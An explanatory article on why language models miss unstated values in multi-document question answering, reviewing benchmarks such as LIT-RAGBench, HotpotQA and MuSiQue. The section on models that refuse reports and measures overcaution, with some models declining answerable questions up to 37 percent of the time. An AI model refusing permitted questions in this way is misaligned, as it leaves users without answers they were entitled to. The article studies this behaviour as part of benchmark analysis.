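# Why language models fail to infer unstated values across several documents

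## What does it mean to infer an unstated value across several documents?

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece from everything written so far. People use them to answer questions about collections of documents such as company filings, contracts or case notes. If a document states the answer, the model only has to find and repeat it. A harder kind of question depends on an *unstated value*, a figure or fact that no document gives but that follows from what the documents do give. A model can repeat every relevant sentence correctly and still miss such a value.

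In an invented example, document A, the annual report of firm X, contains the sentence "revenue was 120 million in 2025, up 20 percent on the year". Document B, a news item about a rival firm Y, gives Y's 2024 revenue as 98 million. The question is how much X's revenue exceeded Y's in 2024.

The answer is 2 million, and it takes more steps than its size suggests. A reader has to find both passages, then match each figure to a company and a year. Y's 98 million fits the question. X's 120 million belongs to the right company and the wrong year, so a value is missing, and noticing this is a step of its own: 120 million is a perfectly good revenue figure for X, and nothing in the sentence marks it as the wrong one to use. Next comes the derivation. "Up 20 percent" means that the 2025 figure is 1.2 times the 2024 figure, so X's revenue in 2024 was 120 / 1.2 = 100 million. Only then can the reader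 compare: 100 - 98 = 2 million. (All this assumes that both firms report in the same currency and that their financial years line up, which real documents do not always grant.)

### Hops, bridges and shortcuts

A *hop* is one inference step that uses one fact. The example is a two-hop question because it needs two facts in sequence. The first hop derives 100 million from the sentence about X, and the second combines that result with the fact about Y. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) first describes a hop as any move from one piece of information to another, but it counts hops by the number of distinct documents a model draws on. Both methods give two hops here. If an industry review printed the two sentences side by side, the document count would fall to one, although the reasoning would be the same. Counting inference steps is therefore the better guide for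 unstated values.

The *bridge* is whatever the first hop produces and the second hop needs. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a collection of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, illustrates the term by asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader must first identify Thom Yorke, the bridge, and then look up his birthday. HotpotQA's bridge questions start from hyperlinks between articles, so the name of the bridge normally appears in the first article, and a reader can find it there. In the running example, the bridge is 100 million, a number that appears in neither document.

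HotpotQA also contains comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. These require finding a fact about each of two things and then comparing them. The revenue question has the same form, except that one of the two facts takes an extra step to work out. Comparison questions are tricky to write well. Yang and colleagues point out that "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" is a poor question, since the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer it. This is a *shortcut*, a way to reach the right answer without making the inference the question was meant to test. The revenue question would have one too if it only asked which firm was larger in 2024. Someone who mistakenly compared X's 2025 revenue with Y's 2024 revenue would still correctly pick X. If Y's revenue had been 105 million, the same mistake would have led to the wrong firm. Asking for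 the size of the difference removes the shortcut, because the mistake then produces a wrong answer, 22 million.

### Getting the documents to the model

A person or program has to give the model documents A and B. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search system fetches passages and a language model answers from them. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts. The retriever takes a search query and returns a set number of chunks, the short segments into which the developer has cut the documents. The generator, which is the language model, receives an instruction, the user's question and the chunks as a single input. The retriever may not return every chunk the answer needs.

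An unstated value makes this worse because the sentence in document A does not contain "2024". According to *ImpliRet* (Taghavi, Modarressi et al., 2025), widely used retrieval systems depend heavily on surface cues such as exact word matches. So a search for X's revenue in 2024 could well favour a passage on X's 2024 product launches over the passage that holds the evidence.

A document that holds needed evidence is a *gold document*, and one that looks relevant but does not hold it is a *distractor*. Here A and B are gold, while X's report for 2022 and a news item on Y's revenue in 2025 would be distractors. Adding X's report for 2024 would turn the derivation into a look-up, because that report would contain the missing figure. Whether a value is unstated therefore depends on the collection, and researchers who build tests control this by assembling the collection themselves. In one HotpotQA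 setting, Yang and colleagues shuffle two gold paragraphs together with eight distractors. They find the distractors by using the question as a search query, so the distractors share its vocabulary.

When the input contains several documents, a wrong answer has at least two possible causes. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, separate the failure to locate evidence from the failure to integrate it. *Recognition* is locating the needed facts in the text, and *joining* is combining them. Dividing 120 by 1.2 doesn't fit this scheme neatly, since it combines two numbers from one sentence before document B is used. It belongs with joining, because a model can find the right sentence and still not do the division. A related measure, the *compositionality gap*, is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those whose component facts it gets right. If a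 model knows all the component facts for 100 questions and misses 40 of the combined answers, its gap is 40 percent.

### Two senses of "implicit"

Much of the relevant research uses the word "implicit", and it uses it for two different things.

In the first sense, "implicit" describes a *fact* that the text does not state directly. Taghavi and colleagues give the example of one bag that costs 2,000 dollars and another that is 20 percent cheaper, from which a reader can work out that the second costs 1,600 dollars. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) and Beyond*, use "implicit facts" for a class of questions that need either simple inference or information from several passages, such as which party holds the majority in the country where Canberra is located. That class is wider than unstated values, since the documents may state both facts (that Canberra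 is in Australia and that a particular party holds the majority there), so that the reader only has to connect them. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper on training models to handle long inputs, comes closer to the narrow idea with questions about several entities' derived attributes, which are "never stated directly in the documents".

In the second sense, the *reasoning* is implicit, meaning the model does not write it down. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Given an input x, a model produces a trace of intermediate steps z, then an answer a that depends on both x and z. The reasoning is explicit if the model writes the trace out as text, and implicit if the trace stays inside the network as patterns of numbers and the model outputs only the answer. Clearer names for the two are *written reasoning*, also known as chain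 of thought, and *latent reasoning*. A *reasoning model* is a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers.

An answer of "2 million" with no visible steps does not prove that the model used latent reasoning. Some products hide the steps a model writes and display only the final answer, but the model can still use those steps. Li and colleagues distinguish latent from written reasoning partly by what the user can see, which is the wrong criterion for this question.

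The two senses vary independently, and the running example can take all four forms:

| | The model writes its steps first | The model must answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Document A states X's 2024 revenue as 100 million** | Copy out 100 and 98, then subtract | Locate 100 and 98 and subtract them with nothing written in between |
| **Document A has only "120 million in 2025, up 20 percent"** | Notice the gap, write 120 / 1.2 = 100, then subtract | Notice the gap, derive 100 and subtract 98, all before the first word of the answer |

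The cells of the table describe different tasks. A model that fails at the top left has probably misread something. At the bottom left, an observer can often find where the model went wrong, because the faulty or missing step is visible in the text. The right-hand column has no written steps, so in its lower cell an observer can't tell from the text whether a wrong answer came from a missed gap, a bad division or a lost intermediate result. A good score in one cell is therefore weak evidence about performance in another, and a paper with "implicit" in its title may be about either a row or a column of the table.

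### Prompt facts and stored facts

A *prompt fact* is in the text the model is reading, and a *stored fact* is one it learned in training. The revenue example uses only prompt facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", which a model without documents has to answer using only stored facts, supplying both John Lennon and Yoko Ono from training. Inferences that need both kinds of fact are common. In an example from Taghavi and colleagues, a model reads "Lenna was at Big Ben" and can infer that Lenna was in the UK only by adding a stored fact about where Big Ben is.

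A model can fail on stored facts and prompt facts for different reasons. It may never have learned a stored fact, or may have learned it only in some other wording, whereas a prompt fact is in the input but the model may not use it. A model might also remember the answer itself. If X were a famous company, the model might remember its 2024 revenue, and a correct answer would not show whether it had done the division. Itai and colleagues invent the companies, products and people in their test so that memory cannot help. One of their questions, about which of two companies ranked higher in 2024, has almost the same structure as the running example.

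### What a transformer does with the text

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, and how a transformer works explains why it matters so much whether a step is written down. The next paragraphs broadly follow the compact account in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which updates the vector at every position in two steps.

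The first move is *attention*, which brings information from one position to another. For position i, the layer computes a score against every position j up to and including i, and converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ that sum to 1. It then forms the weighted sum

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, \mathbf{v}_j$$

where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is a vector computed from position j, and adds the result, after a further matrix multiplication, to what was already at position i. A large weight on the position of "98" thus carries information about Y's revenue to wherever the model needs it. Later positions contribute nothing, since the model reads only backwards. In the second move the layer transforms each position's vector separately, without reference to the others.

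A *forward pass* is one run through the whole stack. At the end of each pass, the model uses the vector at the last position to choose one new token, appends it to the text, and starts another pass over the longer text. It generates all its output this way.

In the revenue question, attention can carry "120" and "20 percent" to the last position because both are in the text, but it cannot carry 100, which is not. If the model must answer at once, its layers must do all the computation the answer requires before it picks the token "2". If it first writes "120 / 1.2 = 100", the previously unstated value becomes part of the input, and attention can reach it in every later pass just as it reaches "98".

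Without written steps, the number of computations a transformer can carry out one after another is limited by its number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps raise the possible number to T. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that intermediate tokens extend what a transformer can compute, by an amount that depends heavily on how many there are. These theorems have limited bearing here because they concern problems that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, and one division followed by one subtraction is not such a problem. Several dozen layers have room for two hops, so if models fail at two, a shortage of layers is not enough to explain it.

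The order of the layers is a more specific constraint. Balesni and colleagues point out that latent two-hop reasoning over stored facts needs two look-ups in order. Suppose the network stores the performer of "Imagine" around layer 20 and Lennon's marriage around layer 10. By the time the first look-up produces "John Lennon", the forward pass is already past the layer that could have used the name. Facts in the prompt are less affected, because attention in every layer can go back to the text. But a network that does use 100 million as an intermediate value still has to finish the division before it can subtract.

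The number of layers per token is also less fixed than in the standard account. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", meaning it sends a token through some of the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the resulting depth is within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, a model from 2023. This allows more latent reasoning, but the amount is still limited, and such a model would still benefit from writing down long calculations.

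*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists the limits of writing steps down: the steps use up space and time, their content may be false, and later passes may not use them. If the model writes down a wrong figure for X's 2024 revenue, later passes can read it back as easily as the correct figure of 100 million.

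## Which models show the failure, and how good is the evidence?

The most direct report of the failure is a short remark in the paper on LIT-RAGBench, the test with invented companies that Itai and colleagues presented at a conference in May 2026. Some models identified a company's 2025 rank and how far it had climbed since 2024, but did not work out its 2024 rank. How much this remark proves depends on the test and the ranking question.

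### How the test works

In LIT-RAGBench, Itai and colleagues give the model a fixed set of passages with each question, so a failed search can't explain a wrong answer. Three native Japanese speakers wrote 54 answerable questions with some help from GPT-5, and two of them reviewed every item. Each question comes with at least eight passages of about 512 tokens each. The passages needed for the answer are shuffled with distractors, which often repeat keywords from the question. The model is told to answer from the passages and to say so if the evidence is missing. Its instructions don't forbid writing out its steps, so the results concern written reasoning more than latent reasoning.

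Another 60 questions call for a refusal. The team made 54 of these by removing the gold passages from the answerable questions. Three more have passages that contradict each other, and in the last three the passage ends partway through the needed information. GPT-5 translated the whole set into English, and people then corrected the translation.

A second model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. A right answer reached by bad reasoning is therefore still marked right. An answer can also be marked wrong even though the model found the right fact, as happened with "500 MB" when the question asked for gigabytes.

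The answerable questions cover four categories. Integration means collecting facts from two or three passages, Logic means recognizing that differently worded statements match, and Table means reading tables. Reasoning, the category that matters here, consists of multi-hop questions and calculations. Of the 54 questions, 42 combine two categories and count toward both. According to slides by Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues on *J-RAGBench*, the earlier Japanese version, the design covers every pairing of skills from different categories. If so, at least 16 of the Reasoning questions also test something else, and at least eight of those involve a table. A model can therefore lose a Reasoning mark because it misread a merged table cell, even if it made no error of inference.

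### What the scores can support

The slides list only 23 questions in the Reasoning category, 12 multi-hop questions and 11 calculations. The published scores fit that total, since 0.870 is 20 out of 23 and 0.130 is 3 out of 23. One question moves a score by more than four percentage points. The table gives the scores for ten of the 15 models, with the number of correct answers in brackets. The last column is the *over-abstention rate*, the share of the 54 answerable questions that a model refused to answer.

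| Model | Reasoning, Japanese | Reasoning, English | Over-abstention, Japanese / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.957 (22) | 0.870 (20) | 0.019 / 0.074 |
| o4-mini | 0.913 (21) | 0.783 (18) | 0.019 / 0.074 |
| GPT-5 | 0.870 (20) | 0.739 (17) | 0.037 / 0.093 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.870 (20) | 0.826 (19) | 0.037 / 0.019 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.826 (19) | 0.696 (16) | 0.074 / 0.074 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.783 (18) | 0.565 (13) | 0.148 / 0.370 |
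| GPT-5-nano | 0.565 (13) | 0.739 (17) | 0.074 / 0.019 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.478 (11) | 0.609 (14) | 0.093 / 0.222 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.348 (8) | 0.609 (14) | 0.167 / 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.130 (3) | 0.261 (6) | 0.204 / 0.222 |

The Llama and Gemma models are *open models*, which anyone can download. The last number in each of their names is the model's size in billions of parameters. The other models in the table run only on their developers' servers, and customers use them through a programming interface, or API.

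With so few questions, chance can change a score substantially. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are too narrow on small tests and can include impossible values. For o3's 22 out of 23, the usual formula gives a range that ends at 1.04, above the maximum of 1. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, among other methods, because it behaves better with small samples. By that method, GPT-5's Japanese score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.68 to 0.95, and Llama-3.1-8B's with one of 0.05 to 0.32. The gap between those two models is far too large to attribute to chance, but o3 and GPT-5 differ by only two questions, which is little evidence that o3 is better.

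The English and Japanese questions are supposed to be the same, so the translation provides another check. Gemma-3-27B got six more right in English than in Japanese, and Claude Sonnet 4 got five fewer. Some of this may reflect how well each model handles each language, and some may come from the translation. The gap between GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B shrinks from nine questions in Japanese to three in English, so the Japanese gap is not a reliable measure of how much better GPT-5 reasons.

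None of these models is newer than August 2025, and OpenAI had reached GPT-5.4 by July 2026, so we can't tell from the scores which current models fail. The scores do show that the category was already easy for the best model of the time. According to Itai and colleagues, o3 solved every calculation, so its one mistake in Japanese was on a multi-hop question.

### What the error analysis adds

Scores don't show why a model failed, so Itai and colleagues read the wrong answers. In their account, small and medium open models and the "mini" API models had limited reasoning ability, and often failed to identify the intermediate entity or refused to answer when the passages lacked an explicit verbal cue. They give the ranking question as an example and add that the problem often appeared together with tables. They consider this consistent with EfficientRAG, a 2024 paper on retrieval for multi-hop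 questions.

In the terms of the previous section, this would be a failure of joining after successful recognition, where the bridge is one that no document states. Itai and colleagues don't say how many models failed the ranking question, which models they were, or how often models failed on other unstated values. They also don't explain how they established that the models had recognised both facts. Presumably the models repeated both facts in their answers.

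The description of mini models also fits the scores poorly. In Japanese, GPT-4.1 mini matched GPT-5, and o4-mini got one more question right than either. GPT-4.1 mini also outscored the full-size GPT-4.1, which got 17 right in each language. Only GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the API models, scored much lower, and only in Japanese. Mini models may still have failed the ranking question in particular, but their scores don't suggest a general weakness in reasoning. The description fits the small and medium open models' scores much better, at least in Japanese.

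The slides on J-RAGBench contain a worked example of a multi-hop failure, but it doesn't involve an unstated value. The question asks which research theme of GreenWave, an invented company, won funding for work on marine plastics. One passage reports that GreenWave's project won a Blue Innovation Research Grant, and another lists the projects funded under that grant. The failing model replied that it had found no clear information, and then mentioned the grant. Itai and colleagues call the grant a "hidden" intermediate entity, but both passages name it. The model only had to connect the two passages, whereas in the ranking question it has to produce a value that appears in neither passage. Itai and colleagues saw refusals like the GreenWave one mostly in models without reasoning training, but this is not evidence about unstated values.

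The error analysis also seems to have been fairly informal. The slides show an addition error and list GPT-5 and o4-mini among the models that avoided it, but the paper reports that both made minor arithmetic errors, possibly on other questions. The costs in the slide's example are 160, 15, 120 and 180 yen, which add up to 475, but the slide gives totals of 375 and 385 yen, one of which is meant to be correct. This is probably a mistake only on the slide, since o3 is unlikely to have scored full marks on the calculations if the reference answer were also wrong.

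### Models that refuse to answer

Some models declined to answer questions that were answerable from the passages. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 did this most, declining 15 percent of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37 percent in English. Llama-3.1-8B came second, with 20 and 22 percent. GPT-4.1 mini declined far fewer, 4 percent in Japanese and 2 percent in English.

Models with similar rates can fail in different ways. In English, Claude Sonnet 4 lost most of its marks by refusing to answer, while Llama-3.1-8B more often answered incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 38 marks across the four categories. Each question carries one or two marks, and only 12 carry one, so it got at most 25 questions wrong, and 20 of those were refusals. The same arithmetic gives Llama-3.1-8B between 30 and 35 questions wrong, of which 12 were refusals.

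Claude Sonnet 4 was also the best at refusing when it should, scoring 95 percent on those questions in Japanese and 97 percent in English. Itai and colleagues suggest that it sets a cautious threshold, and that the weaker models fall back on refusing when they are unsure. The instructions may also encourage refusals. A model told to admit when evidence is missing could easily mistake an unstated value for missing evidence, and refusing is correct on 60 of the 114 questions. But the published rates combine all four categories, so they don't show how many refusals involved an unstated value. Large tables split across several passages also caused some refusals.

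Later systems also refuse in this way. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) traces each failure of a retrieval system either to the search or to the model that writes the answer. In its pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals even though the retrieved text contained the answer. The study's main test, in August 2026, ran OpenAI's retrieval product on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. The pilot result supports the general point about excessive caution, but it has less bearing on inference because the answer was already in the text.

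### Does the ranking question test the inference?

Itai and colleagues illustrate the Reasoning category with a question about which of two companies, X or Y, ranked higher in 2024. In one passage, X ranks 2nd in 2025, up one position from 2024. In the other, Y ranks 1st in 2024. The intended reasoning is that X ranked 3rd in 2024, so Y ranked higher.

A reader can answer the question without inferring X's 2024 rank, because Y ranked first and nobody can rank higher. A model that makes the mistake being tested, using X's 2025 rank as its 2024 rank, compares 2nd with 1st and also answers Y, so the judge would mark it correct. Older collections of multi-hop questions have similar shortcuts.

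This makes the reported failures a little puzzling. If models saw the question in this form and failed only to infer X's 2024 rank, they should still have answered Y. They may have refused to answer, or applied the change in the wrong direction, which puts X 1st in 2024 and produces a tie. The most likely explanation may be that the illustration simplifies the real question, as the slides openly do with one of their examples. According to the paper's text, the question requires "inference of a company's 2024 ranking", and a question that asked for the rank itself would not have this shortcut.

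The problem is easy to fix. Suppose a model must say whether X or Y ranked higher in 2024, given that X ranked 2nd in 2025, up two places from 2024, and Y ranked 3rd in 2024. X was 4th in 2024, so the correct answer is Y, but a model that uses X's 2025 rank will answer X. Y's rank alone isn't enough to answer the question either.

One shortcut survives this change. Y is the only company with a stated 2024 rank, and a model could pick it for that reason alone. A companion question in which X has fallen closes that route:

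| Version | Correct answer | Answer from X's 2025 rank | Answer from picking the company with a stated 2024 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published:** X 2nd in 2025, up one place; Y 1st in 2024 | Y (X was 3rd) | Y | Y |
| **Repaired:** X 2nd in 2025, up two places; Y 3rd in 2024 | Y (X was 4th) | X | Y |
| **Companion:** X 4th in 2025, down two places; Y 3rd in 2024 | X (X was 2nd) | Y | Y |

Only a model that derives X's 2024 rank can reliably get both new versions right. A model that guesses would get both right a quarter of the time, so a proper test needs many such pairs with different numbers, or must also ask for X's 2024 rank. Asking how many places separated the companies worked for the revenue question but doesn't help here, because the correct answer is one place in both new versions and the mistaken calculation also gives one place.

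A test would also need a control in which the passage states X's 2024 rank. Itai and colleagues describe no such control. Without one, a wrong answer might come from treating 4th as higher than 3rd because 4 is the larger number, rather than from failing to infer an unstated value.

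## What do tests of question answering across several documents measure?

Most research on combining facts from several texts uses questions whose answer is a name, place or date stated in one of the texts. From these questions, researchers have learned a lot about how models reach right answers without making the intended inference, but much less about how models handle values that no text states.

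Earlier tests rarely required more than one text. SQuAD is a 2016 collection of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs, and Yang and colleagues note in their HotpotQA paper that most of these questions can be answered by matching them to one sentence. TriviaQA and SearchQA, both from 2017, came with several documents per question, but a few neighbouring sentences in one document were usually enough to answer it.

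The designers of multi-hop tests wanted to change two things. No single passage should be enough to answer the question, and the second search should depend on the result of the first. Someone who wants the birthday of Radiohead's singer can't search for it before finding the name Thom Yorke. Yang and colleagues measured how much this dependency matters. With ten paragraphs in front of it, including both gold ones, their 2018 model scored 59 on bridge questions and 55 on comparison questions. When it had to rely on a search of all of Wikipedia, its score fell to 30 on bridge questions but only to 51 on comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both things to look up, so one search can find both paragraphs. (These are *F1* scores, which give an answer 100 points if its words match the reference answer and partial credit if only some do. *Exact match* gives no partial credit.)

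The revenue question names both firms, X and Y, so its search is of the easier kind. The dependency is in the arithmetic, since X's 100 million must be worked out before Y's 98 million can be subtracted from it. Both kinds of question count as multi-hop. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) observe in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* that the idea of multiple hops is somewhat abstract, so the tasks given this name vary widely.

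### How the first collections were built

Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site wrote the HotpotQA questions. Each worker saw two paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. About three in four pairs came from linked articles and led to bridge questions. The rest came from 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and led to comparison questions. To answer one bridge question, a reader must name the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the band's album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other describes Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer.

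Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, used a program to generate the 192,606 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA. The program uses facts from Wikidata, a database that stores them as triples such as (Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln). For a bridge question, it finds two triples that share an entity, called the bridge, and fills in a template. From the triple above and (Nancy Hanks Lincoln, father, James Hanks), it can generate a question about who Lincoln's maternal grandfather was. It also checks that the first Wikipedia paragraph mentions the bridge but not the answer, and that the second mentions the answer.

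Ho and colleagues call this an inference question because a logical rule turns "mother" and "father" into "maternal grandfather". Only 4 percent of the questions in the collection are of this type. Another 45 percent chain two relations that have no such rule, such as "Who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*?" Comparisons make up 30 percent, and the remaining 21 percent combine chaining with comparison. For example, to say whether the director of *La La Land* or the director of *Tenet* was born first, a reader needs four paragraphs, one for each film and one for each director.

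Early models scored well below people on these tests, though those scores are now out of date. On HotpotQA, the 2018 model scored 59 and a human worker 91. On a sample of 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model scored 58 and graduate students averaged 82. At the time, the difference looked like a large gap in reasoning that better models would gradually close.

### Right answers without the intended inference

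Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not combine information across paragraphs. It used BERT, an early transformer, to separately read each of the ten paragraphs supplied with a HotpotQA question, and returned the answer from the paragraph it ranked highest. It scored 67, while the best score on the public leaderboard at the time was about 70.

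For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The reader is meant to find the reserve, learn that it protects bonobos, and then look up their former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

People can use the same shortcuts. In a sample of 200 bridge questions, students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87, while another group who saw only nine, with one of the two gold paragraphs missing, scored 82. Min and colleagues also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed more than one hop. Another 35 had distractors that were too weak, as in the bonobo question, 26 contained a condition that a reader could ignore, 8 were simple one-hop questions, and 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

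Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. On those that clearly needed both facts, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the one-paragraph model scored 54, which is close to guessing. For bridge questions, an obvious fix is to choose harder distractors. When Min and colleagues picked the paragraphs that best fooled their model, its score over the whole test fell from 67 to 47. After they retrained it with these harder distractors, its score rose to 60.

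Ho and colleagues found that a single-hop model could also solve about 80 percent of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, even though the dataset's program checked for two hops. They moved those questions into the training set and drew the test questions from the rest.

When a model that can't combine paragraphs still answers correctly, it shows that shortcuts exist, but not how much an ordinary model with access to everything depends on them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this dependence in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. They use the term *disconnected reasoning* for cases where a model finds the facts it needs without using one to select the other. For example, a question might ask which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. The model is meant to find the year, 1947, and then use it to find the country. But if the documents mention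 only one country gaining independence, the model can answer "India" without checking the year.

Their test removes one gold fact from the documents and asks the model the question, then restores that fact, removes the other and asks again. It keeps whichever answer the model is more confident about. Neither run contains both facts, so a correct answer did not require connecting them. XLNet, a transformer from 2019, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA with all the documents. By this measure, only 17.5 of those points required connecting the two facts. A much simpler model scored roughly as many points that required connecting the facts, so most of XLNet's lead over it came from better use of shortcuts.

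The measure can be unfair to a model that learned the removed fact in training. The model can connect that fact with the remaining one, but its answer will still count as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It is probably larger for current models, which have learned far more facts than XLNet had.

### How MuSiQue closed the shortcuts

A year later the same team published *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a collection designed to resist disconnected reasoning. They took single-hop questions from five existing collections and looked for pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, who appears in "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Together they become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", and the answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba.

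Trivedi and colleagues explain the aim with a small calculation. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If it follows the whole chain, it answers a question with $k$ hops correctly with probability at most $p^k$. Suppose it can also answer the last hop correctly with probability $r$ without knowing the earlier results. If $r$ is larger than $p^k$, skipping the chain works better. With $p = 0.8$ and four hops, $p^k$ is about 0.41, so a model that can guess the last hop half the time does better by skipping ahead to it. The researchers therefore wanted questions with $r < p^k$.

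To find pairs in which the second question depended on the first answer, the team blanked out that answer in the second question, as in "Who succeeded ___?", and gave the question to trained models along with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still answer, the team rejected the pair. Only 26.5 percent of the second questions passed. The team also discarded first questions that models could answer without reading any paragraphs, and made sure that the training questions shared no facts with the test questions. The distractors were gold paragraphs from other questions, so that the gold paragraphs would not stand out. Crowd workers then wrote the final wording. The finished dataset has about 25,000 questions, each with two to four hops and 20 paragraphs. Another version gives every question an unanswerable counterpart.

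The filters worked, as a one-paragraph model scored 32 on the new questions but would have scored 59 without the blanking step. The table shows these results alongside recent scores from *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models. All figures are F1 scores.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-paragraph model, 2021 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
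| Model limited to disconnected reasoning, 2021 | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Human readers, 125 questions each | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 80.2 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4 | 77.9 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5 | 82.9 | 74.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is within about three points of the human readers on the two older collections, and stronger models have come out since. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA therefore have little room left to show differences between good models. The comparison on MuSiQue flatters the models, because the human readers had to find the evidence among 20 paragraphs, while Yun and colleagues seem to have given the models only the gold ones. (Their MuSiQue scores for two models are identical to those they report for a gold-only setting.)

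Scores are lower when a system has to search for the evidence. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini retrieved its own passages and answered 51.9 percent of the MuSiQue questions correctly. The retrieved text often lacked a needed fact, which accounts for some of the errors.

### Invented facts, false trails and recorded steps

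MuSiQue's filters date from 2021, so they could remove only questions that the models of that time could answer from memory. Yun and colleagues describe a current language model that correctly names the founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF* without seeing any documents. In another of their examples, a model had to name the county of a man's birthplace and answered "Hancock County" because one paragraph placed the city of Greenfield there. The model could not answer when asked directly where the man was born.

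CRiT-QA is meant to block both routes. Yun and colleagues took MuSiQue questions and had a language model replace every intermediate and final answer with an invented one, then rewrite the gold paragraphs to match. The questions stay the same, so a model that answers from memory gets them wrong. For each hop, they also added a set of paragraphs that departs from the correct chain at that point and leads to a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person or city.

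On the original gold paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an exact-match score of 59.1. Its score fell to 50.9 with the invented facts and to 47.7 once the false trails were added. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, fell from 35.0 to 24.8 and then to 19.3. With no paragraphs, both models scored zero, so neither could answer from memory. However, the paper's main results give Gemini 44.3, not 47.7, for the complete test, and 44.3 agrees with the separate scores for two, three and four hops. If 44.3 is right, the false trails lowered Gemini's score by 6.6 points instead of about 3.

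The cause of the drops is less clear. A model that falls back on a stored fact will lose points on the invented paragraphs, but so will a careful reader if the rewriting introduced mistakes, and Yun and colleagues report no human score that would distinguish the two explanations. Longer chains were also harder, with GPT-4o falling from 44 on two-hop questions to 32 on four-hop ones. But each extra hop also adds another false trail, so the hops alone may not account for the whole drop.

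NeoQA, published by Glockner and colleagues in 2025, uses invented events so that models can't answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues say its documents are based on timelines of fictional events and its questions are about entities involved in several of those events. In their experiments, the position of the gold documents in the input mattered much less on NeoQA than on MuSiQue. Two collections from 2024 test retrieval and answering together. MultiHop-RAG, by Tang and Yang, uses news articles, and FRAMES, by researchers at Harvard and Google, has questions that require several Wikipedia articles and sometimes a calculation.

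All these tests mainly judge the final answer. *BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) also records the evidence for each step, so that researchers can check whether a model used that evidence. Language models wrote and screened its 11,857 questions, which are about 262 computer science papers. Each question is limited to one paper, so the difficulty lies in combining text, tables and figures from many of its pages.

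Even so, two of the results bear on derived numbers. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 5. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.8 on questions about causes and 4.2 on questions that called for a summary, but only 3.7 on comparative questions, most of which compare numbers. Its average was nearly the same for questions with two hops (4.43) and three or more (4.42), so the type of step seems to matter more than the number of steps. Tables may explain part of the low score on comparative questions, since papers put most of their numbers in tables, and all but one of the models did clearly worse when the main evidence was in a table. Gemini's average on comparative questions fell from 3.2 to 1.0 when a retrieval system selected three pages for it.

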